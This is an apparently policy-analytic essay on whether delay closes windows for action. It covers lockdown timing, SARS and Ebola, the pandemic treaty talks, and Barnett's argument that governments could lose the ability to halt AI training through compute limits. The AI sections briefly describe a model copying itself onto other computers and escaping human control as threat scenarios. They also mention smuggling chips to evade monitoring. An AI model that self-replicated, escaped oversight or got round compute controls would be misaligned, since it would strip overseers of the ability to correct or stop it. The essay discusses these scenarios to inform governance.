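Several groups have estimated what would have happened if governments had acted sooner or later. Shengjie Lai and colleagues simulated the epidemic in China, using phone location data to model how infected people traveled between cities. They estimated that China would have had 67 times as many cases by February 29, 2020 without any restrictions, a figure that *China's Fight Against COVID-19* also cites. They also estimated that the same restrictions would have prevented 66 percent of cases if imposed one week earlier and 95 percent if imposed three weeks earlier.

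Another model of China, by Yang and colleagues, gave a stronger effect. According to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, it predicted 351,874 cases if the measures had come five days later and 40,991 if five days earlier. In *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19*, Dehning and colleagues fitted a model to German data. In their model, each infected person infected 0.41 others a day and 12 percent recovered each day, so infections grew at a net rate of 0.29 a day and doubled every 2.4 days. Moving restrictions by five days in either direction changed total cases at least threefold.

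Sen Pei and colleagues at Columbia University modeled the spread of COVID-19 in every U.S. county and shifted the dates of control measures. In the model, starting the same measures a week earlier led to 62 percent fewer reported infections (range 55 to 68 percent) and 55 percent fewer deaths (range 46 to 62 percent) by early May 2020, according to the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020). Reviewers for the Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium at Johns Hopkins University objected that the model lumped all control measures together, making it impossible to tell which ones mattered, and that the results applied mainly to large cities.

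In November 2025, the official UK Covid Inquiry similarly concluded that the response of the country's four governments was "too little, too late" (UK Covid Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). According to modeling cited by the inquiry, a lockdown one week before March 23, 2020, would have reduced deaths in England up to July 1 by 48 percent, or about 23,000 (Ireland, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, 2025).

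| Place | Change in timing | Estimated effect | Factor for each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day doubling, no model | One week earlier | 80% fewer infections | 5 |
| China (Yang) | Ten days' difference | 88% fewer cases | 4.5 |
| China (Lai) | One week earlier | 66% fewer cases | 2.9 |
| United States | One week earlier | 62% fewer infections | 2.6 |
| United States | One week earlier | 55% fewer deaths | 2.2 |
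| England | One week earlier | 48% fewer deaths | 1.9 |

All of these effects are smaller than the simple arithmetic suggests. A likely reason is that many people had begun to stay home before their governments told them to, so infections were no longer doubling every three days in the week before a lockdown. Lockdowns also did little to stop the virus spreading inside hospitals and nursing homes.

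The best objection to the British figure rests on the same change in behavior. The statistician Simon Wood worked backward from the dates of deaths to the dates of infection and concluded that new infections in England were probably already falling before March 23. If so, the legal order did less than the inquiry assumed, and the benefit of issuing it a week earlier depends on whether people would also have changed their habits that early, when far fewer had died. The figure also counts deaths only up to July 1. Some people whom an earlier lockdown protected in the spring might have died in the winter wave, although others would have lived to get the vaccine.

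A commentary in UnHerd (2025) went further, accusing the inquiry of ignoring peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected mortality. Studies that compare countries after the fact often find smaller effects than models do. But governments with the worst outbreaks tended to impose the strictest measures, which makes those measures look less effective than they were.

*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of the orders, treated as a continuous variable, shifted the epidemic's peak by only about a day. Regions that acted late did much worse on this measure, so the researchers suggested there might be a threshold date. But epidemics that peak on the same day can reach very different heights, so the timing of the peak is a poor guide to how many people died.

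Timing also greatly affected how long restrictions lasted. *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2020) estimated that each day's delay in social distancing put off containment by 2.4 days, with a range of 1 to 3.9. A figure above one is reasonable because infections usually fall more slowly than they rise. If they double every three days before a lockdown and halve every seven days during it, each day of delay adds more than two days of lockdown.

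This also helps support another of the inquiry's conclusions, reported by Firstpost, that February 2020 was a "lost month" and that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary. The claim about earlier restrictions is less certain than the benefit of an earlier lockdown, because it assumes that milder measures would have been enough to make infections fall.

There is good evidence that longer delays in imposing restrictions in spring 2020 did more harm, even if the figure of 23,000 is not exact. No study found a day after which restrictions stopped helping.

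### Why SARS stopped and Ebola nearly didn't

SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one that causes Covid-19, spread in southern China for about four months before the WHO issued a global alert in March 2003. It reached more than two dozen countries, infected over 8,000 people and killed nearly 800. Yet by July health workers had ended the outbreak without a vaccine. Containment was still possible after a delay that would have made it hopeless with Covid-19.

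The main reason is when patients become infectious. Let R be the number of people each patient infects if nobody takes precautions, and p the share of those infections that happen before symptoms appear. If health workers isolate every patient at the first symptom, each patient infects only

R × p

others, and the outbreak shrinks if this is less than 1. For SARS, R was about 3, and a 2004 analysis by Christophe Fraser and colleagues put p at no more than 11 percent, which gives 0.33. Patients were most infectious in their second week of illness, when many were already in the hospital, so isolation worked even when it came several days late. For Covid-19, R was about 2.5 at first, and an early estimate by Xi He and colleagues put p at 44 percent. That gives 1.1, so even perfect isolation of the sick would not have been enough.

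Like SARS, Ebola rarely spreads from people who have not yet fallen ill. In July 2014 a sick traveler flew to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. Nigerian health workers traced almost 900 contacts, and the outbreak ended after 20 cases. But in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the virus had spread for months in places with few doctors, and by August there were far more patients than beds.

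On September 23, 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported Ebola cases by January 20, 2015, if nothing changed, or 1.4 million including unreported cases. In the same model, the epidemic was almost over by that date if 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. Each month's delay in reaching that share roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases. Cases in Liberia were doubling every 15 to 20 days, which multiplies them by about 3 to 4 in 30 days.

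The United Nations then gave responders 60 days from October 1 to isolate 70 percent of patients and safely bury 70 percent of the dead, whose bodies are highly infectious. The head of the UN mission told the Security Council that if they failed, the world would face a situation for which it had no plan.

By December 1 they had met the targets only in part, and Sierra Leone had clearly missed them. The epidemic still declined. By January 2015 Liberia and Sierra Leone had reported about 19,000 cases, roughly a thirtieth of the 550,000 the CDC had projected. By the end of the epidemic, over 28,000 people had fallen ill in West Africa and more than 11,000 had died.

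Foreign aid can explain only part of the decline of Ebola in Liberia. New infections began to fall in the autumn, before most of the planned treatment units had opened. American troops built 11 of these units, which treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and nine of the 11 treated none. Communities had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, often with help from local health teams. The CDC's worst-case projection assumed no such changes.

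Action after the 60-day deadline still ended the outbreak in Sierra Leone, so the window had not closed. The 1.4 million figure was for a scenario in which nobody responded, so it isn't a failed prediction, but it is poor evidence of what the foreign response prevented. The CDC's estimate of the effect of delay has held up better than either number. Responders in Lagos, who acted within days, had 20 cases to deal with, while responders who acted after months had thousands.

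### Warnings that a pandemic was coming

Officials have to decide how much to spend on preparing for an outbreak before there are any cases to count, and the outbreak may not come for decades.

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that appeared related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Health officials advised President Gerald Ford to vaccinate the whole population before the flu season. Manufacturers needed months to make the vaccine, so Ford had to decide in the spring. About 45 million people, a fifth of the population, got the vaccine that autumn. The virus never spread beyond the base, and the government stopped the program in December because about one in every 100,000 vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis.

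The claim that Americans needed the vaccine by autumn is rated "did not close". Four-fifths of them had not been vaccinated by then, and the predicted harm did not occur. Vaccinating the other fifth can't have prevented it, because the virus had already disappeared.

Officials had combined two decisions with different deadlines: whether to make the vaccine and whether to give it to people. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who studied the program for the government, argued that the two should have been separated. With a stockpile, officials could still have vaccinated everyone if a second outbreak appeared. Officials had replied that flu could cross the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. This is a serious argument, since the program took ten weeks to reach a fifth of the population. But by autumn nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere else, which made the case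 for waiting much stronger.

The next alarm concerned H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about half of the people known to have caught it. In September 2005 David Nabarro, whom the UN had just appointed to coordinate its response, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. The WHO quickly pointed to its own estimate of up to 7.4 million deaths. Governments bought antiviral drugs and wrote pandemic plans, but H5N1 still doesn't spread easily from person to person and has infected roughly 1,000 people since 2003. A much milder flu from pigs caused the next pandemic, in 2009.

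The H5N1 warning can't be scored, because it had no date and the virus is still circulating. In 2024 it began spreading among American dairy cattle. Preparation probably didn't prevent a pandemic, since stockpiling drugs doesn't stop a virus from mutating in birds. Killing infected poultry may have reduced the chance of a pandemic somewhat.

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned of "a very real threat" from a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It said the world was unprepared and listed steps for governments to complete within a year, but Covid-19 appeared three months later.

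The board was right about the danger and about the lack of preparation. It did not predict that a pandemic was about to start, and its one-year timetable was a schedule for reviewing progress, not an estimate of when action would be too late. If the chance of a severe pandemic were 2 percent in any year, a panel that issued the same warning every year would eventually, by chance, publish one just before a pandemic.

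A correct warning without a date can still justify spending money soon. If a pandemic has a 2 percent chance of starting each year and preparation would halve the damage, each year of delay costs 1 percent of the damage on average, or $100 billion for a $10 trillion pandemic. The cost of delay is the same this year as next, so it is a reason to act promptly but not a reason to think that a window is about to close.

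It also assumes that preparation works, and Covid-19 raised doubts about how well anyone can measure preparedness. A month after the board's report, an index of health security ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries in the world. Both later had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries ranked far below them.

### Reform after Covid-19

Health officials often describe a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest soon after. From 2021 many of them warned that the chance to reform the international system would fade along with Covid-19. This claim about what Kingdon called a policy window can be checked against what governments have done since.

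Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting and responding to outbreaks, took effect on September 19, 2025 (WHO, 2025), but the new pandemic treaty has taken longer.

| Deadline | What was due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | The Pandemic Agreement | Missed |
| May 2025 | The Pandemic Agreement | Met, but without its most disputed part |
| May 2026 | The missing annex | Missed |
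| May 2027 | The missing annex | Still to come |

Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples of dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. Governments adopted the treaty in May 2025, but it still has no legal force because they can't sign or ratify it until they have settled the annex.

In February 2026 Tedros said he was "confident" that negotiators would finish the annex to the pandemic agreement in time for that May (Health Times, *WHO member states advance key annex to pandemic agreement*, 2026). On May 1 they agreed that they needed up to another year (WHO, 2026). A seventh round of talks in July also ended without a breakthrough (BSS, *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September*, 2026). After the ninth round, in November, a co-chair reported considerable progress on both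 access and benefits, and News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) lists further rounds for January, February and March.

Negotiators disagree about whether the delay matters. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who co-chaired the original talks, called a long negotiation "quite risky" because the diplomats and health experts who began it would leave. In Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026), she argued that an imperfect agreement is better than none because governments can build on it. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes.

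Who is right depends largely on whether governments would strengthen a weak annex later. They did strengthen the Montreal Protocol, whose first limits were much too weak. But in the pandemic talks each side has something the other wants, and poorer countries that promised now to share their samples would have less to bargain with later.

Neither a new Ebola emergency nor the approaching deadline has yet produced an agreement in the talks. Health authorities were fighting the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo while delegates met in September (Patnaik, 2026, *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*). At the end of October, the headline of International Health Policies' *IHP news 904* (2026) described the response to the outbreak as "Not winning so far".

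Governments still say they care about pandemic preparedness. This autumn the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on it with only three votes against (Cullinan, 2026, *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*). The July draft recognized progress since 2023 but called the world "still insufficiently prepared" (United Nations, 2026, *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure*).

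Funding shows interest in preparedness better than declarations do. In February 2026 the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Fletcher, 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). The WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion a year in additional international funding, so the award would cover about 5 percent of one year's need. Germany, long one of the largest donors to global health, plans to cut its budgets for global health and crisis preparedness while increasing defense spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). The United States has left the WHO.

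The warning that reform would fade had no date attached, so it can't be judged right or wrong as a whole. Anyone who said in 2021 that governments had to write new rules within a year or two or lose the chance was wrong, because governments adopted the pandemic treaty in 2025 and are still negotiating over it. The prediction looks more accurate for funding, which needs fresh approval in every budget and has no ongoing negotiations to sustain it.

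## The argument that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Governments might decide in a few years that AI has become too dangerous to develop further, and then find that they can no longer stop it. Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives the fullest version of this warning. It specifies an actor (the major governments together), an action (limiting the training of new AI systems) and a harm (a catastrophe, possibly human extinction), but no date.

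Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. The argument is meant to persuade people who don't want a halt, because governments would only have to keep the ability to impose one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) called this ability an "Off Switch" and thought it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to have one.

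### What governments would have to control

Developers make AI systems from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most advanced systems need thousands of specialized chips in large data centers that use a lot of electricity, and that a few companies dominate key steps in making those chips. Governments can therefore find the chips, count them and deny people access to them.

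Barnett's plan follows a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that measured each training run by its total number of arithmetic operations:

- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
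- Anyone with computing power greater than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data center.
- Governments would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or helps people evade the rules.
- Each country could check that the others were complying.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much compute as the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, but Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would prevent useful new ones, require the United States to give up its lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

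The plan focuses on training because running a finished model is much harder to police. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere. Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly enough to include a model that could substantially help build a more dangerous one. By that definition, governments could miss their chance well before any model could cause a catastrophe itself.

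### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett describes 15 developments that could defeat such a plan, in four groups, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | People defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments can't find existing chips; they can't track new ones | |
| Training limits | | Developers train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute |
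| Dangerous models | | | Someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads by itself |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the great powers change | |

Governments might lose track of chips because smugglers leave no records, or because states that expect a ban stockpile them. Governments may also refuse to let rivals inspect the chips in their military data centers.

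A dangerous model is hard to get rid of because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted a model on its government's orders, a rival government might not believe it had done so. If a model could copy itself and find computers to run on, the remaining options would be extreme. Barnett cites a RAND study of measures such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, but the pulses might not disable shielded data centers.

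The ratings are Barnett's own judgments. Most seem reasonable, since researchers can't unlearn an algorithm, while governments do change their minds about inspections. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deeply distrusting each other.

But rating each development separately makes some of them look safer than they are. By Barnett's account, eight of the other 14 could lead directly to someone training a dangerous model. A country can reverse its refusal to allow inspections, for example, but if it has trained such a model by then, inspectors can't undo that. A policy window that would normally reopen could therefore close permanently.

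### How long a limit on compute would last

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 1,000 times more compute than an unmonitored cluster can supply. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of *a* each year, the gap closes in

ln(1,000) / ln(*a*) years.

Barnett cites estimates of *a* from 3 to 60. The gap would close in about 6.3 years if *a* is 3 and about 1.7 years if it is 60.

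A gap of 1,000 is plausible. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed for a year would do about 2.5 × 10²³. A thousand times that is 2.5 × 10²⁶. But nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and the four that would ban large training runs set the limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If models became dangerous at the lowest of these limits, the gap would be only a factor of four and would close in 15 months even at the slow rate. At the highest limit, it would last seven and a half years. The choice of threshold therefore matters about as much as the speed of progress.

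Estimates of that speed vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found improvements of 2 to 6 times a year, which would close the gap in 4 to 10 years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a figure of 3.2, based on the falling price of running models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Ho gave a personal best guess of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It averages trends at different levels of ability, using weights the author chose. The median of the same trends was 16, and the author expected about 20 for the following year.

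*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest estimate. An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed or replaced the main innovations of those years one at a time in small models, and combined the results with published estimates. They could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Most of the rest came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, mainly the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

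| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small training runs | Under 1.5× | Over 16 |
| Ho, based on the same experiments, runs of 10²³ operations | 2.2× | 8.6 |
| Barnett, low end | 3× | 6.3 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2× | 5.9 |
| Ho, best guess | 10× | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2.5 |
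| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 1.7 |

The row for 10²³ operations is the better guide to how much time governments would have if a ban left people with only small clusters. Gundlach and colleagues' result seems to imply much more time, but their experiments only covered runs of up to about 10¹⁸ operations. A cluster permitted under the ban could do more than 100,000 times as much in a year, which is enough to benefit from the Transformer. Ho warns, however, that the 10²³ row extrapolates the experiments across five orders of magnitude.

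The highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger in this case. They measure how little compute developers need to match a level of ability that somebody has already reached, and one way to do that is to train a model on a stronger model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Developers could not use this method to build the first dangerous model, because they would have no such model to imitate.

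A ban could also change what researchers work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that progress has so far favored large training runs, but that a lasting limit on compute might lead people to find algorithms that make better use of small ones. This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Cheaper hardware matters less under a limit on computing power, but it would help anyone hiding an illegal cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the 6.3 years would shrink to about 5.1 for someone with a fixed budget.

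The same formula gives the effect of waiting. Suppose the treaty's research restrictions slowed progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5. If governments started now, with a gap of 1,000, the limit would work for 17 years. If they waited three years, the gap would shrink to 37 and the limit would work for only nine years. The loss is serious, but it builds up steadily, and no single year is the last in which starting would help.

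### Four premises

The argument for acting now rests on four premises:

1. Some of the changes that would defeat restraint can't be undone.
2. Those changes are already under way.
3. Nobody will be able to see the point of no return in advance.
4. The measures that would keep the option open are cheap.

Some changes can't be undone, but "too late" depends on how far governments are willing to go. If developers learned to train dangerous models across many small clusters, governments could lower the size limit, restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Barnett suggests all three measures but admits that they would be more intrusive and less reliable. For many of the 15 developments, the warning is that delay would leave governments with worse options. The public release of a dangerous model that runs on a few chips would come much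 closer to being irreversible.

There is also good evidence that some of the changes have begun. Barnett cites news reports from 2026 that American prosecutors had charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and that the US government had cleared sales of advanced chips to ten Chinese firms. Researchers have also trained a model with 72 billion parameters on computers connected over the internet. But most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, and Barnett thinks a simpler way of making advanced chips is unlikely to appear soon.

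Political willingness to act on AI, meanwhile, has grown. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that clear evidence of AI's risks and a public backlash had made policymakers "unusually open to forward-looking actions". The chance of restraining AI is the chance that governments agree to try, multiplied by the chance that their rules then work. If the first is rising while the second falls, the overall chance could be rising or falling.

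A more serious problem with the claim that early measures impose little burden is that the ones Barnett recommends would not stop algorithms from improving, which Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett recommends that governments track chips, keep their production concentrated, develop ways to monitor their use, require companies to report on their models, and talk to rival governments. Most of these measures protect the plan against hardware problems, which Barnett rates as difficult or possible to reverse. To stop algorithms from improving, governments would have to restrict research, which is one of the burdensome steps that, according to the argument, they can postpone.

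A defender can reply that controlling hardware still gives governments more time. If better tracking made the largest hidden cluster ten times smaller, the gap would take another 2.1 years to close at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast one. Reports on new models could also warn governments before someone trained a dangerous one. These benefits are real, but they delay the closing of the window without preventing it.

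### What the option is worth

Economists have a way to value keeping an option open, even if people may never use it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers natural land that someone wants to develop. People can preserve the land now and still develop it later, but they can't get the wilderness back once they develop it. If they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

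The ability to restrain AI can be valued in a similar way. Let *p* be the chance that AI turns out to need restraint, *q* the chance that governments recognize this in time and are willing to act, *s*₁ their chance of success if they have kept the option, *s*₀ their chance if they haven't, and *H* the net harm that success would prevent. Keeping the option is worth

*p* × *q* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *H*.

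Suppose *p* is 10 percent, *s*₁ is 50 percent, *s*₀ is 20 percent, and the harm is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If governments were sure to recognize the danger in time, the option would be worth $3 trillion. If they had only a one-in-five chance of doing so, it would be worth $600 billion. Even the lower figure would pay for a great deal of chip tracking, so one can support cheap measures without thinking a catastrophe is likely.

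Under this formula, the option is worth nothing if governments never find out when to use it. Barnett doubts that current tests can show how dangerous a model is. If they can't, *q* may be low, and better testing would then be worth more than better control of chips. The option is also worth nothing if *s*₁ and *s*₀ are equal, either because the window has already closed or because governments could restrain AI just as well without preparing.

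Irreversibility can also be a reason to wait before making rules. The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. A country that gave up a lead in AI, or built a large agency it couldn't later close, would have lost options too. If people learn about AI's harms mainly by watching others use it, holding back its use also delays that learning.

Some economic models support caution, though they don't settle the matter. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modeled a technology that raises productivity but may be misused, in a society that learns about the risks over time. They found that gradual adoption was best, and that if the possible damage was large and grew with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower for technologies that promised faster growth. But their model is about how fast businesses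 should adopt a technology, while Barnett's concern is whether anyone should train the next one.

### Too early or too late

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technology. Early on, regulators could easily change a technology's course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so established that changing it is difficult and expensive. Barnett emphasizes the second half of this Collingridge dilemma, while critics of early regulation emphasize the first.

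Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also think heavy regulation of nuclear power has caused many deaths, because people kept burning dirtier fuels. Bad laws tend to last because it is hard to pass new laws to replace them.

Amodei describes the same difficulty inside Anthropic. When the company set a list of safety requirements for its future models, items that turned out to matter little could take up 95 percent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. Laws are harder to revise than company policies, so Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify mandatory testing and letting the government block unsafe models, but not yet stronger measures.

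Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argue that governments should avoid restricting AI for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate it, by hiring experts, testing models, protecting whistleblowers and helping companies guard their secrets. These preparations take years. If governments start only when the risks are unmistakable, Winter and Bullock warn, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." They too are claiming that a window is closing, but their claim is about the skills of governments rather than the spread of chips.

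This plan shares much with Barnett's, including company reporting, whistleblower protection and outside testing. The two differ mainly on what comes next. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI would be bad policy and has no realistic chance in the near future. Barnett would answer that if algorithms keep improving in the meantime, their well-staffed agencies may have nothing left that they can enforce. Both could be right. The measures they agree on are useful whether or not a halt ever becomes necessary, so the case for them is much stronger than the case for restricting research today.

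One objection to preparation is that officials who are given the means to intervene will start to see reasons to use them. Bullock (2026) concedes that nobody can promise they won't, and wants elected politicians to supervise them closely. A reader of that article pointed to a more practical obstacle. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court had ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices privacy and technology companies, was no longer independent of the president, and expertise is hard to build in an agency whose leaders the president can dismiss at will. Another reader thought that building the capacity to act was easier than deciding when to use it, which is the problem of *q* again.

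### A threshold that nobody can detect

If nobody can tell when the window has closed, nothing seems able to prove the warning wrong. Someone could say in 2030, and again in 2035, that the point of no return may be close. Someone else could use the same uncertainty to argue that the point has already passed and there is no reason to act. The problem is worse if, as Barnett writes, there are "no reliable indicators before a point of no return".

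One reply is that a warning about a risk can be good advice even if nobody can test it in advance. Governments don't know the temperature at which the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse, but each tenth of a degree of warming still makes a collapse more likely. Similarly, each smuggled chip and each better algorithm makes restraint somewhat less likely to work. This is a sound reason to act, but it supports only the modest claim that delay reduces the chance of success. To show that the window is about to close, someone would need to estimate where the threshold lies.

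The ice sheet comparison also makes the warning look stronger than it is. Climate scientists can give a range for the threshold, and they measure the temperature every day. Barnett gives no range for how many untracked chips would be too many, or for how capable a model could safely become. Without those ranges, a government can't tell whether waiting a year adds 1 percent or 30 percent to the risk.

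Some parts of the argument can still be tested. Researchers can measure how fast the need for compute falls, estimate how many chips are unaccounted for and test how well distributed training works. Later events could also refute the warning. For example, if governments set up an effective system of limits in 2035, that would disprove a claim that 2030 was too late. But if governments never try, nobody will learn whether they could have succeeded.

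### Governing AI as it spreads

Others doubt that training is the right place to intervene. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They argued that a new model can appear suddenly, but businesses, hospitals and armies take years or decades to reorganize around it, which gives governments time to learn what goes wrong and make rules for each use. They preferred to make society more resilient, for example through better cybersecurity, and thought that trying to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power dangerously.

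On this view, most of the chances to govern a powerful model come after it is trained, so training one doesn't close a window. People made cars, aircraft and medicines much safer long after inventing them. If AI follows the same course, Barnett's plan would give up large benefits to preserve an option that nobody needs.

AI has spread faster in some places than the comparison with electricity suggests. Amodei notes that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code in 2022, yet four years later they were doing most of the programming at the major AI companies. But those companies are unusually eager to adopt AI, and hospitals and courts may do so much more slowly.

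The disagreement depends mostly on how AI would cause harm. If it does damage mainly through the companies and agencies that use it, governments can regulate those users and correct their mistakes. If a few people with one stolen copy could cause a catastrophe, or if a model could escape human control, rules for companies and agencies would not help. Barnett and Scher also doubt that society can protect itself well enough, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against.

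### Who gains from limits on chips

Critics of AI regulation often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. Strict rules could protect the leading AI companies from competition, because small companies and universities may not be able to afford the auditors, inspectors and secure data centers that large companies can.

Some of Barnett's proposals would concentrate control over AI computing, whatever their purpose. Governments would limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. They would also try to keep chip production in a few hands. Sastry and colleagues, who favor using compute to govern AI, list the concentration of power among the main risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from the rules.

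Regulatory capture is a less convincing explanation of the wider argument. A halt would stop the largest AI companies from building their next models, and Barnett expects them to lobby against it. Company support for milder rules deserves more suspicion. Anthropic sells frontier models and advocates mandatory testing for them, so it could benefit if its rivals found the tests harder to pass. But a company's motives don't show whether chips are spreading or algorithms improving. They are a good reason to check who would bear the cost of complying with each rule, and to design it so that small developers don't bear that cost.

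Governments can also abuse powers to restrain AI. Winter and Bullock left broad emergency powers out of their proposals for this reason. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. A system for shutting down dangerous AI could also be used against a critic's AI, so the value of keeping that option depends partly on who would control it.

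### The race with China

Supporters of faster development also claim that a window is closing. They say that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI and may lose the lead for good if they slow down. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make autocracy permanent, and wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves while denying them to their adversaries.

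Both sides agree that the United States would gain little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it did, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Barnett therefore wants a global agreement with inspections, but supporters of the race doubt that China would accept or obey one. The failure of the Baruch Plan shows how hard such an agreement can be to reach when each country wants the other to take the first risk.

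Barnett and Scher judge that an American government project to reach advanced AI first would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach to AI risks conflict with China and undermines progress toward a global framework for AI safety. A six-month lead would leave the United States little time to stop and fix a dangerous model before China caught up.

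Export controls on chips appeal to both camps because they slow China down and keep the hardware where governments can find it. But Sastry and colleagues warn that controls give countries a reason to build separate supply chains. If China developed its own advanced chip industry in response, the American lead would shrink and inspectors enforcing an international agreement would have many more factories to monitor.

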